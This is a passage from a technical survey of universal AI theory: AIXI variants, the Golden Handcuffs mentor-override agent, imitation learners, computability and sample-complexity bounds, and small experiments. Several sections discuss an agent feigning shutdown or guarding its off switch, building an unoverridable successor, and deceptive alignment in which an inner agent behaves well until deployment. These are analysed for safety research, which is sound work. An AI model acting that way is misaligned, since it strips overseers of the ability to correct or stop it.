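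If the mentors' policies have short programs, taking an action that no mentor would ever take is a simple event, and the agent never does it. The agent can still combine permitted actions in ways that no mentor would.

### What the protection costs

Under this schedule of rollouts, the mentors' share of control falls slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$, a rollout that begins near step $10^6$ lasts about 230 steps, and the agent starts one on 1% of the steps at which it can. Mentors are then in control about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about 26% near step $10^9$ and 4% near step $10^{12}$. At one step a second, $10^{12}$ steps take about 32,000 years.

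The choice of $L$ matters even more, because $L$ appears in every bound. The table assumes $\gamma=0.99$, a single mentor and a true environment with weight $2^{-100}$. The last column gives the number of steps before the regret bound becomes tighter than the trivial bound of 1 on the gap.

| $L$ | Longest event description covered, in bits | Expected overrides, at most | Steps before the regret bound is informative |
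|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10-C$ | $7\times10^{6}$ | $2\times10^{25}$ |
| $10^6$ | $20-C$ | $7\times10^{9}$ | $2\times10^{43}$ |
| $10^{30}$ | $100-C$ | $7\times10^{33}$ | $2\times10^{187}$ |

With $L=1{,}000$, the agent may need about seven million overrides, and if $C$ is positive, it has guaranteed protection only against events with descriptions of fewer than ten bits, which almost nothing worth preventing has. Covering a 100-bit event requires an $L$ of at least about $10^{30}$ times the constant $2^C$, and the limit on overrides then exceeds the number of steps any machine will ever take. These are worst-case bounds, and the agent might do far better. But raising $L$ strengthens the safety guarantee and weakens the efficiency guarantee, so the two theorems can be combined only for the same $L$.

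A program that recognises a real catastrophe from camera images and motor commands would need far more than 100 bits. If it took a million bits, $L$ would have to exceed $10^{301{,}000}$. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to determine whether any setting gives acceptable performance and safety on real tasks.

### Limits that remain

The agent is not computable. The pessimist's theorem suggests a partial remedy of restricting the prior so that it defends only against events that a program can detect quickly, but Ebtekar and Cohen still expect the result to be very slow. They hope that neural networks approximate ideal prediction well enough for engineers to adapt the design.

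The override also blocks good actions that no mentor has taken. Suppose $E$ is the event that the agent submits a correct proof of some famous conjecture. A proof checker can recognise $E$, so with a large enough $L$ the agent will never submit such a proof before a mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

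The theorem protects people only from events that the mentors never cause. This is a strong condition because, as the coin-tossing example showed, each mentor may take over in a situation that other policies created. A surgeon who would never lose a patient in an ordinary operation may lose one if someone else made the first incision.

Designers could build an agent that always plans as if nobody will press its off switch, so that it has no reason to guard the switch. If it learned that its operators would scrap it unless the switch worked, it might pretend to be off when they pressed it. The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if it will never have to yield, but its own predicted value triggers the handover, and a mentor actually takes control. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to be more robust. They concede that the agent could build a successor without the override, and that a mentor who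 then took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

The Golden Handcuffs agent gets its pessimism from rewards that its designers added. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) look for a source of pessimism in AIXI's ordinary prior. That prior's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of its programs stop producing output. Theorists usually treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match any real chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

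An agent that takes this view has a set of probability distributions, one for each possible way of distributing the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a generalised average that here equals the lowest expected value over the set. This is worst-case planning again, but only for the part of the future that the prior does not predict.

They give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives the reward. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

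| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, worst case, when rewards can only be 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance, worst case, when a reward of 0 is also possible | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |

If the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst that can follow an ending is a reward of 1 forever, so the agent takes the risk. If a reward of 0 is possible, the worst case is as bad as death and the two readings agree. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this holds generally when rewards can be 0 but not negative, so AIXI's standard value formula is already a worst-case value in that setting.

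The readings also differ when rewards are negative. If death counts as a reward of 0, an agent that expects negative rewards can do better by ending the interaction, and earlier work on AIXI found such suicidal behaviour. In the worst-case reading, ending the interaction is never better than receiving the worst possible reward.

The worst-case value also has a technical advantage, since for suitable goals a program can approximate it from below. This is not always possible when the missing probability counts as death. The property is convenient, but Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. A designer could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The post *Take over my project* suggests that worst-case planning might be right for agents with limited computing power that use a universal prior, but its author had only partial notes towards a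 proof and wanted someone else to finish the work.

### Imitating without a reward

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It has no reward, so it has no incentive to tamper with one. Earlier theory covered tasks that restart, such as driving with a new car after every crash. Their agent gets no restarts, and it can ask the demonstrator to act at any step.

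The imitator keeps a posterior over possible demonstrator policies and considers every policy whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose it is considering two policies. One accepts a request with probability 0.7 and refuses it with probability 0.3, and the other does each with probability 0.5. The imitator then accepts with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

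If $w$ is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, the imitator takes that policy seriously at every step of its life with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The chance of asking, $\theta_t$, must also shrink, because

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^{3}\Big]\;\le\;|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, as long as the true policy stays in the serious set, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

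They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits when the evidence reaches 100 to 1 that the features are being chosen with the wrong probabilities. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the travel agent and $\alpha=10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

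The theorem is much less encouraging than the experiment. If the half-million models start out equally likely, it bounds the sum of cubes only by about $2\times10^{50}$. In the experiment, the true policy was also certain to be in the class. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are the assumption that the class contains the true policy and the choice of $\alpha$, which requires an estimate of $w$.

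Their safety theorem applies when the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. If an event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator. But the bound weakens quickly. With two actions, $w=1/1{,}000$ and $\alpha=10^{-6}$, it guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1% for 1,000 steps only if the probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-7{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

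A cruder argument gives a tighter bound over such a short run. While the true policy is in the serious set, the imitator's own probability of taking any action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Asking the demonstrator for help adds the demonstrator's choices, which can at most double the action's total probability. Over 1,000 steps, an event's probability can therefore grow by a factor of at most $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Both arguments rule out anything the demonstrator would never do, since a probability of zero stays at zero, but neither helps with disasters that people cause rarely.

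In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find that penalizing reward-seeking agents for straying from a predictive imitator is unreliable.

### Is a pure imitator safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a simple case for imitators that goes beyond the theorems. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They then reply to six arguments that something could still go badly wrong.

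Three of these arguments suppose that a goal-directed process develops inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choices about what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices would seek the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a process would need a model of what its choices affect. A model in which its choices affect only the current computation fits all its experience and is simpler than one in which they affect a computer on Earth. The same argument was made about a chess program in the debate about reward tampering, and it is persuasive here for the same reason. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which might plan to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out.

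The third is the deceptive alignment argument of Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Cohen and Hutter adapt to imitators. An inner agent might imitate well during training in order to survive until deployment, then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter object that nothing in the training task requires the agent to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next update. Its only job during training would also be to approve the output of the part that imitates. A constant signal of approval would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. Their point about beliefs also seems weaker for a system that learns from text describing how developers train such systems, since it could get the idea from that text.

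The other arguments suppose that the imitator adopts a wrong explanation of its data:

- Paul Christiano's malign prior argument applies to imitators as well. Cohen and Hutter reply that "beings elsewhere are broadcasting data sampled from important, exploitable worlds" is more complicated than "the data come from an important, exploitable world", which explains the same observations without the beings.
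- David Krueger suggested that "achieve X optimally" may be simpler than "achieve X as a person would". They answer that even very thorough people don't seize the world to make sure of X, so the data easily distinguish the two.
- Gwern Branwen imagined a system that comes to think it is writing the story of an AI that takes over. But a human author can't write a plan that would really work, and neither would a faithful imitation of one.

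One critic of the simple case objects that nobody has data on what a person would do after suddenly gaining the power to dominate everyone else, and that some people would surely use it. This is a fair objection to any imitator that becomes much more powerful than the people it copies. The critic still thinks imitation is probably safe, because it seems unlikely to produce such power.

It is unclear whether a pure imitator would be useful enough to rely on. People keep learning for months as they work on a problem, so a good imitator would have to imitate that learning too. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that an imitator can't do this, however much context it has, because the true hypothesis lies far outside its hypothesis space. In the terms used above, the demonstrator's policy would have no prior support. One proposed test uses AlphaZero, a program that learned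 chess by playing against itself. A network that had seen every stage of AlphaZero's progress up to a rating of 2500 would have to continue that progress to 3500 without further training. Critics are confident that it would fail, but one defender expects future imitators to succeed if they can play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

Developers could add a separate learning process, but the argument for safety would then no longer apply. If an agent learned Pac-Man from people who were kind to the ghosts and then trained on its score, it would soon stop being kind. Leading language models have a similar history. Cohen and colleagues describe them as reinforcement learners penalized for departing from a purely predictive model, so even a sound proof that imitation is safe would cover only the predictive model.

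## What the ideal costs in computing and in time

Most of the agents described so far compute with a mixture over infinitely many programs, and most of their guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited experience. A real system has to choose its next action by a deadline and be useful within its working life.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy and then stop. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the right one. The standard example of a problem that is limit computable but not computable is whether a given program halts. We can answer "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once, so it is eventually right, but while it remains "no" we can't tell whether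 it is final.

Deciding whether a program halts on *every* possible input is harder still. No ordinary computer can even converge on the answer in all cases, but a computer with a black box that solves the halting problem could. Theorists sort such problems into levels, each needing a stronger black box than the one below. Computable problems are on level 1, limit-computable problems are on level 2, and problems that become limit computable with a halting box are on level 3.

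In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) place several ideal agents in the arithmetical hierarchy. They argue that an ideal agent is useful only if an ordinary computer can approximate it, so it should be limit computable.

AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's choices. A second program could then act as an environment that predicts each of AIXI's actions, giving a reward of 0 as long as AIXI acts as predicted and 1 forever after its first departure. This environment would be computable and deterministic, so its posterior weight would never fall below its prior weight $w$. AIXI would learn that its own policy earned nothing, while departing from it was worth at least $w$. It would eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

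AIXI's exact choices may be harder to compute than its values, because two actions can tie. A program can approximate both values more and more closely without ever establishing whether they are equal. Choosing any action within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best doesn't require detecting ties, so it is one level lower in each row of the table.

| Agent | Level that suffices for exact choices | Level that suffices within a tolerance |
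|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows its computable environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI | 3 | 2 |
| BayesExp | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with Hutter's older definition of value | 4 | 3 |

The older definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops. An agent using it therefore prefers a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without reward, to a reward of 1, after which the environment ends.

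Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the older definition and only for some universal machines. With the usual definition, AIXI's exact position between computable and level 3 is an open question. The position of its near-optimal versions is also partly open. They are limit computable, and for at least one universal machine they are not computable, but Leike and Hutter don't prove this for every machine.

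They also constructed a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. It follows BayesExp's rule but replaces the two exact policies with approximations. At step $t$, its reward-seeking policy is within $2^{-t}$ of the best, and its information-seeking policy is within half the exploration threshold of the best. The threshold must shrink slowly enough compared with the horizon; with $\gamma=0.99$, for example, $1/\sqrt t$ works.

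### Why a limit gives no deadline

At each step, such an agent takes the action that a converging calculation settles on. A real agent has to act without knowing whether the calculation has settled. No program can work out a safe waiting time in general. If one could, we could run the calculation for that long and read off the answer, but the problem is not computable.

Any guess at how long to wait for a program to halt can be far too low. Among the simplest Turing machines with two, three, four and five internal states, the longest runs that eventually halt take 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the longest such run exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below, so a waiting time based on the smaller machines would be far too short for some six-state machines.

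Stopping the calculation at a fixed deadline makes the agent's policy computable. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic computable policy can be weakly optimal in all computable environments, so the agent loses that guarantee. Hutter concedes that computability in the limit, with no deadline, has no direct practical use because convergence is extremely slow and we can never be sure that it is complete.

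### AIXItl

Hutter's report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, from 2000, already considers a computable alternative. AIXI*tl* searches only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most time $t$ per step. Each program proposes an action and claims a value for it. The agent works as follows:

1. Before acting, go through every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never claims more than AIXI's mixture would justify.
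2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs for time $t$. If one fails to finish, treat its claim as 0.
4. Take the action with the highest claim.

Hutter proved that AIXI*tl*'s estimate of its own value is always at least as high as that of any program within these limits that has such a proof. The agent's running time per step is of order $2^l t$. If $l$ is 100 bits and $t$ is a microsecond, each step takes about $4\times10^{16}$ years. The initial search through proofs takes time of order $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$, which for 1,000-bit proofs is about $10^{307}$ operations. Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about, so the search would usually take far longer than all the agent's later decisions.

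As Hutter says, AIXI*tl* matches any such program up to a constant factor in running time, but that factor is $2^l$. A neural network with a billion parameters is a program of billions of bits, and nobody knows how to prove that such a network never overstates its value. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that AIXI*tl* matches programs that act well but cannot justify their actions. In addition, the agent may switch programs at every step, so each program has to continue plans that others began, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

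### The cost of looking ahead

Planning takes a great deal of computation even when the agent knows its environment. With 10 actions and 10 possible percepts (each an observation together with its reward), each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 100. A 20-step plan therefore has $10^{40}$ futures. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ of them per second would need about $3\times10^{14}$ years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only one and a half steps further in the same time.

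Hutter also analysed a more direct approximation, which plans by exhaustive search with a mixture of all environments up to $l$ bits long. Its computing time includes a further factor of $2^l$, or about $10^{30}$ for 100-bit environments. The agent would outperform any exhaustive chess player with $2^l$ times less computing time, but Hutter points out that such players play very poorly.

Planning takes so much computation because no history repeats. In a Markov environment, the planner can instead work backwards through a table of states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 outcomes for each action and 20 steps, this takes only about two million operations.

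Most of this saving disappears if the agent can't observe the state. Leike and Hutter cite several classic results for this case. Deciding whether any policy exceeds a given expected reward over a limited horizon is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Theorists expect the worst cases to take exponential time. The problem remains this hard even if actions only reveal the hidden state and never change it. With no limit on the horizon, planning becomes undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly. A discounting agent can avoid undecidability by ignoring the distant future and accepting a small error, but planning over a long horizon still takes a lot of computation.

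These are worst-case results, and Genewein and colleagues observe that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing than such bounds suggest. Exhaustive search fails on almost everything except toy problems, but heuristics and learned estimates of value can cut the number of futures a planner has to consider. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the known brute-force algorithms for approaching AIXI's score would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for each further gain of the same size.

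### Penalising slow programs

Another way to reduce the cost is to give less prior weight to programs that run slowly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such *speed prior* in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own, which gives a sequence $x$ the weight

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

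where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the time it takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much weight as one extra bit of program. The penalty is mild, since a program that needs $10^{20}$ computing steps for each symbol loses only about 66 bits compared with one that needs a single step. Schmidhuber's version works similarly but counts each bit of program twice.

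Suppose a 100-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print the first $n$ symbols of the true sequence. Those symbols then have a weight of at least $2^{-100}/n^2$, so the predictor makes at most about 140 wrong guesses in a million symbols. This limit grows slowly with $n$, whereas with an ordinary simplicity prior it would stay at 100.

| | Variant by Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
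| Errors on sequences that a program prints in polynomial time | Grow logarithmically | Grow logarithmically |
| Learns noisy sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | Yes | Open question |
| Computing time that always suffices | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| Computing time that suffices on polynomial-time sequences | Exponential | Polynomial |

The method that Filan and colleagues give for Schmidhuber's prior has a worst-case upper bound of more than $10^{60}$ operations for a history of only 100 binary symbols.

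Neither predictor can run in polynomial time on every sequence. If one could, another polynomial-time program could run it and always print the symbol to which it assigned the lower probability. The predictor would then be wrong at every step on a sequence it is supposed to learn with few errors. Filan and colleagues note that Solomonoff's predictor has the same limitation. Each of these predictors learns every sequence in a certain class, so it can't belong to that class itself. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but its user must fix a time limit on the sources in advance, and it may fail on slower ones.

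The results in the table cover prediction alone, so an agent would have to pay for planning as well.

### Any finite delay is allowed

Even with unlimited computing power, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent could take decades to learn. Suppose an agent with this guarantee, such as Inq, acts at random for its first billion steps, or about 32 years at one step per second, and then starts as if it were new. What remains of a computable environment after those steps is itself a computable environment, so the delayed agent is also strongly asymptotically optimal.

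The same argument works for any other finite delay, so a limit theorem is compatible with every finite record of behavior, good or bad. To support a claim about a system's working life, a developer needs a bound that specifies a number of steps.

### Fast prediction and slow action

The bound on total prediction error, $\ln(1/w)$, does include numbers. It grows only in proportion to the length of the true model, although the number of rival models grows exponentially:

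| Length of the true model | Bound on total expected error | Most steps with an error above 0.01 nats, on average | Duration at ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 69 nats | 6,900 | 12 minutes |
| 1 million bits | 690,000 nats | 69 million | 80 days |
| 1 billion bits | 690 million nats | 69 billion | 220 years |

A billion bits is about 125 megabytes, which is modest for a program that has to predict people as well as machinery. If each step brings one binary observation from a deterministic world, a predictor that always assigns probability 50% also stays within the last bound until the billionth step, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has learned anything before then. The agent could learn sooner from richer observations.

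Acting well can take far longer than predicting well. Suppose a lock has a million equally likely combinations, and an agent tries them one by one. It needs half a million attempts on average, but its total prediction error by the time the lock opens is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8 nats, because it rightly expects almost every attempt to fail.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds on this kind of delay. Their agent, MERL, starts with $N$ candidate environments. It finds the two candidates and the policy for which predicted rewards differ most. If the difference is large, it follows that policy for one effective horizon and compares the actual reward with both predictions. It discards a candidate once that candidate's prediction errors add up to more than chance would explain. If all the differences are small, the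 remaining candidates assign nearly the same value to every policy MERL might follow, so it acts as if the first one were the true environment.

With high probability, the number of steps at which MERL falls short of the best attainable value by more than a chosen tolerance is at most roughly proportional to $N$, the number of models in the class. No agent can do much better in general, because if only one of $N$ actions is slightly better than the others, trying one action reveals little about the rest. The number of suboptimal steps can therefore grow like $N$, while total prediction error grows like $\ln N$. For a class containing all billion-bit programs, $N$ is about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

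The constants are large too. For ten candidates, $\gamma=0.9$, a tolerance of 5% of the maximum value and 99% confidence, the explicit upper bound is about $8\times10^{13}$ steps. Ignoring constants, the lower bound for the hardest classes of this size is around 200,000 steps.

For an infinite class, the same method works if a finite number of candidates can approximate all the others to within the tolerance. The class of all computable environments has no such finite set, and Lattimore and colleagues note that no agent has a single finite bound that holds for the whole class. Structure in the class can make much smaller bounds possible. In Markov environments, MERL's bound grows exponentially with the number of states, but other methods have bounds that grow at most quadratically, because one observation can rule out a large share of the candidates. When the agent can't see the state, exponential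 bounds are essentially the best possible.

Like asymptotic optimality, a bound on the number of bad steps does not account for the harm done by traps. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes of environments, the agent with the fewest suboptimal steps would immediately jump into a trap. They consider this a flaw in the criterion, since no sensible measure would favour such an agent.

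### Confidence with no schedule

The total error of Solomonoff's predictor on a computable sequence has a finite bound, even though, as shown earlier, the probability it assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. These results are compatible because the remaining error is spread unevenly across the sequence.

For each step $n$, the mixture contains a program that copies the true sequence until step $n$ and then prints something else. The program has to specify $n$, so its weight is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest description of $n$. Most numbers near $10^{100}$ take over 300 bits to describe, so the predictor assigns a negligible probability to an error at those steps. But $10^{100}$ itself has a very short description. If that description takes 20 bits, the predictor assigns a probability of about one in a million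 to an error at that step, even after $10^{100}-1$ correct predictions. Even larger numbers can have equally short descriptions.

These occasional doubts add up to a finite total. But a designer who plans to trust the predictor once its doubt stays below some threshold for good can't calculate when that will be.

### Safety and competitiveness in the same limit

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano argued that anyone who analyses an agent's safety in the limit should analyse its competitiveness in the same limit. If an algorithm becomes safe only because it has become extremely inefficient, the limit is a poor guide to a system that people would use.

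For example, BoMAI, the boxed agent that plans one episode at a time, is guaranteed to become safe only when its model of the room, including the person in it, is extremely accurate. Christiano asked why someone with such a good model of physics wouldn't simply simulate that person and give them a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful.

Cohen agreed with the principle but denied that BoMAI's safety depended on inefficiency. Early on, BoMAI would use rough models of people because its prior would penalise slow programs. Cohen expected it to far surpass human performance even then, since people also manage with rough models of each other. He therefore thought BoMAI would be much more useful per unit of computation than a simulated person.

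Christiano replied that BoMAI's planner evaluates its model for every possible sequence of actions, which is about a billion evaluations for an episode of 30 binary choices. With the same amount of computation, one could consult a billion simulated people, who could divide up the same search but would probably find something smarter to do.

Cohen answered that a practical version would replace exhaustive planning with sampling or something better, and that the question was whether the framework allows this. Researchers would then have to check whether the replacement broke the safety argument, for instance by letting a goal-directed process develop inside the search. Christiano was sympathetic but preferred to state what a realistic planner can do, then prove how to use any planner with those abilities safely.

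Christiano's suggestion seems like the better standard. Cohen's answer makes BoMAI more plausible as a design, but the theorem doesn't cover the competitive version, which is a different algorithm.

### Guarantees for bounded reasoners

Some theorists assume limited computing power from the start instead of scaling down an ideal that has unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues list *logical induction* among the frameworks that AIXI's limitations have motivated. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

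A logical inductor sets prices in an imaginary betting market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. By definition, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market keeps pricing statements such as "the millionth digit of π is 7" at 0.30, while 7 turns up 10% of the time. A trader who sells these shares gains an average of 0.20 on each, or about 200 after 1,000 sales. Since the profit can't grow without limit, the prices must eventually approach 0.10.

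Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Its guarantee is only that no efficient strategy can keep exploiting its mistakes, so the truth doesn't need to be in a model class. If a program can efficiently list provable statements, the probability the inductor assigns to each statement by the time it is listed approaches 1 as the list grows, even if proving the statements would take far longer. But the theorem doesn't determine how many early statements the inductor will assign poor probabilities to, and the known algorithm is much too slow to use.

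Logical induction only makes predictions. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a similar theory for decisions, called *bounded inductive rationality*. In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and follow those whose predictions hold up. It must also not overestimate its rewards in the long run.

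One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that starts with 10 units, bids 0.8 and collects 0.3 loses 0.5 units per win and runs out of money after 20 wins. Small allowances let it bid again later, in case its predictions have become accurate.

This theory doesn't require prior support either, and it can handle environments that contain predictions of the agent. But it guarantees success only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. The agent also has to keep testing promising hypotheses, however rarely, so it faces the same risk of irreversible mistakes as other agents that never stop exploring.

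### Whether to study agents that nobody can run

The founders of AIXI Labs defend the study of intractable ideals. They say they would study efficient, provably correct algorithms for general environments if any existed, but they consider worst-case tractability too restrictive a requirement. AI has succeeded by using learned heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case, and a theory built only on provably efficient algorithms would in effect have to replace deep learning. Textbook theories with efficient algorithms often assume that environments have no traps, which the founders regard as central to safety. They plan to prove results about variants of AIXI, then adapt the promising methods to language-model agents and test them.

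A commenter objected that AIXI Labs would have to work with approximations anyway, because real systems have limited time for each decision. The person who replied accepted this, but added that the organisation would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and might advise against it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of recent progress in AI.

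The defence works best for negative results. A proof that no policy can have some property, however much computing it uses, also applies to every policy that a real computer can run. One example is the theorem that asymptotically optimal agents eventually try everything. Positive results need a separate argument that the approximation preserves whatever the proof relied on. Success on typical problems doesn't show this, because a heuristic that fails once in a million cases may be excellent for earning reward yet unacceptable if those failures are disasters.

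The Golden Handcuffs agent's safety proof shows how an approximation could lose a guarantee without any visible sign. The proof relies on the small weights the agent gives to hypotheses about disasters that never happen. If one of these hypotheses has weight $2^{-100}$, a neural network trained to predict could leave it out, and its total prediction error would fall by less than $10^{-30}$ nats. Training for accurate prediction therefore does nothing to preserve the hypothesis, and no test of predictive accuracy could detect its absence.

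## What tests on approximations and neural networks show

Researchers have run small approximations of some of the agents in the theorems on mazes and simple games. They have also tested whether neural networks come to behave like parts of the ideal agent. Each experiment drops an assumption that a proof relied on, which limits what the result can show.

### AIXI on a workstation

Joel Veness and colleagues built the best-known working version of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). Its model class consists of trees that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, 32 to 96 in the experiments. A method called context tree weighting calculates the Bayesian mixture over all these trees without listing them. To plan, the agent samples possible futures, concentrates on the promising ones, and looks two to twelve steps ahead.

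In each task, the agent first learned while taking a large share of its actions at random. Veness and colleagues then switched off the random actions and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows how much experience and computing time the agent needed to play near-optimally. The last two columns compare the full planner with a simpler one, which tries each first action, continues at random, and averages the results.

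| Task | Steps of experience | Seconds per action | Reward, full planner | Reward, simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker, a three-card game | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |

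Long plans made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen for a tiger while seated, then stand up and open the door without the tiger. Veness and colleagues think this is because an accurate model mattered more than deep planning in most of their tasks. They also tested the agent on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, most of them hidden from it. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

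The supporting theorem covers a Bayesian agent that plans over its whole lifespan, in ergodic environments that depend only on a fixed amount of recent history. As the lifespan grows, the agent's average reward approaches the optimum. The working agent doesn't plan over its whole lifespan, so it can't rely on its plans to explore and needs random actions. With the tic-tac-toe settings, it chooses at random on about 79% of its first 500,000 steps. The experiments therefore show that a Bayesian mixture with a limited planner can learn small games, but they don't test AIXI's way of exploring. The model class is also far smaller than AIXI's. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or sound.

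### Universal agents in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared several of the theoretical agents in a 10-by-10 maze with one hidden dispenser, which paid out 75% of the time. They ran each agent 50 times with a discount factor of 0.99. The planner sampled 600 futures and looked six steps ahead. (Mentee's designers later used a similar maze with traps.)

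Unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, but the Bayesian agent did much better in the maze. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis that introduced the software, reports that none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. A Thompson sampler draws one possible position for the dispenser, walks there and waits. If that position is more than six steps away, the planner finds no reward and the agent does nothing useful.

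The approximation can't explore for a whole effective horizon at a time. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) describes such exploration as necessary for asymptotic optimality. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps carry less than 6% of the discount weight. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a slow start even with a perfect planner, but it shows that a better guarantee doesn't always mean better performance. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead, because Thompson sampling plans with only one candidate at a time.

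In a larger maze, the Bayesian agent settled for an inferior dispenser and never found the best one, much like the "good enough effect" in Orseau's proof. Other results depended heavily on the set-up. Aslanides and colleagues found that the Bayesian agent earned significantly more with a model that treated each tile as a separate unknown than with one in which only the dispenser's position was unknown. The thesis reports the opposite for the same two models and explains that the first kept the agent exploring after it had found the only dispenser. Rankings from one small maze are therefore weak evidence about the agents in general.

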